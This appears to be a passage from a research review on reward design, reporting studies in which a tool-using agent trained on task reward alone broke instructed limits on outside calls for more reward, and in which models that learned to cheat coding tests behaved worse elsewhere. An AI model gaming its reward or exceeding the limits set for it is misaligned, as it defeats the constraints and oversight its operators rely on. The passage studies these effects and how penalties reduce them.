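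### Rewarding the task but not the limits

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied a reward that measures the task accurately but leaves out the constraints, the reverse of IF-RLVR. The policy, Qwen3.5 4B, was an agent that used software tools to complete tasks, and its instructions stated limits such as a maximum number of calls to an outside service. It could complete every task within the limits, but breaking them earned more reward.

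Training on the task reward alone raised both the amount of real work and the number of violations. On one task, violations that paid better than any permitted strategy reached 97.9 percent after 128 updates, although only a quarter of the training tasks offered such a temptation. Shen then subtracted 1 from the reward whenever a program found a violation anywhere in the agent's history:

R = R_task − I,

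where I is 1 if the agent broke a limit and 0 if it didn't. The penalty carried over to new kinds of work. On 32 unseen tasks in which the rules for evidence changed along the way, the policy trained with the penalty finished the job without a violation 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for the policy trained on the task reward alone. Both policies completed all of the real work.

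The results resemble those of IF-RLVR. Shen's task-only policy sacrificed the limits because its reward left them out, just as checker-only policies sacrifice the request when their reward leaves it out. Neither outcome needs to be explained by a general disposition to cheat. The penalty result is encouraging for the use of checkers, since the policy learned to respect limits in new settings from a simple pass-or-fail check when the reward included the task. But these were limits on an agent's actions, and the experiment doesn't show that training on word limits would have the same effect.

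### The untested link

The evidence shows that IF-RLVR can teach a policy to neglect the request, that training on conflicts between instructions can improve safety, and that learning to cheat on coding tests can lead to misconduct elsewhere. No published study appears to have tested whether ordinary constraint training leads to deception, sabotage or similar misconduct, so the claim that it does is conjecture. The WildJailbreak results cover only compliance with harmful requests.

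The experiment would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could run a model through the situations that Jose and Stastny used, both before and after checker-only training. They would also need to test a version trained on the same prompts with a reward that protects the answer, such as CALIF, to separate the effect of gaming the checkers from that of practicing constraints. They would need several runs of each version, because misconduct scores vary a good deal between runs.

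Asking models what they think of gaming a checker would not be enough to show whether training had changed their conduct. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged, so the documents seemed to have had the same effect as the reassuring prompt. But after it learned to cheat on the coding tests, it behaved worse in the other situations than models that had never seen the documents.
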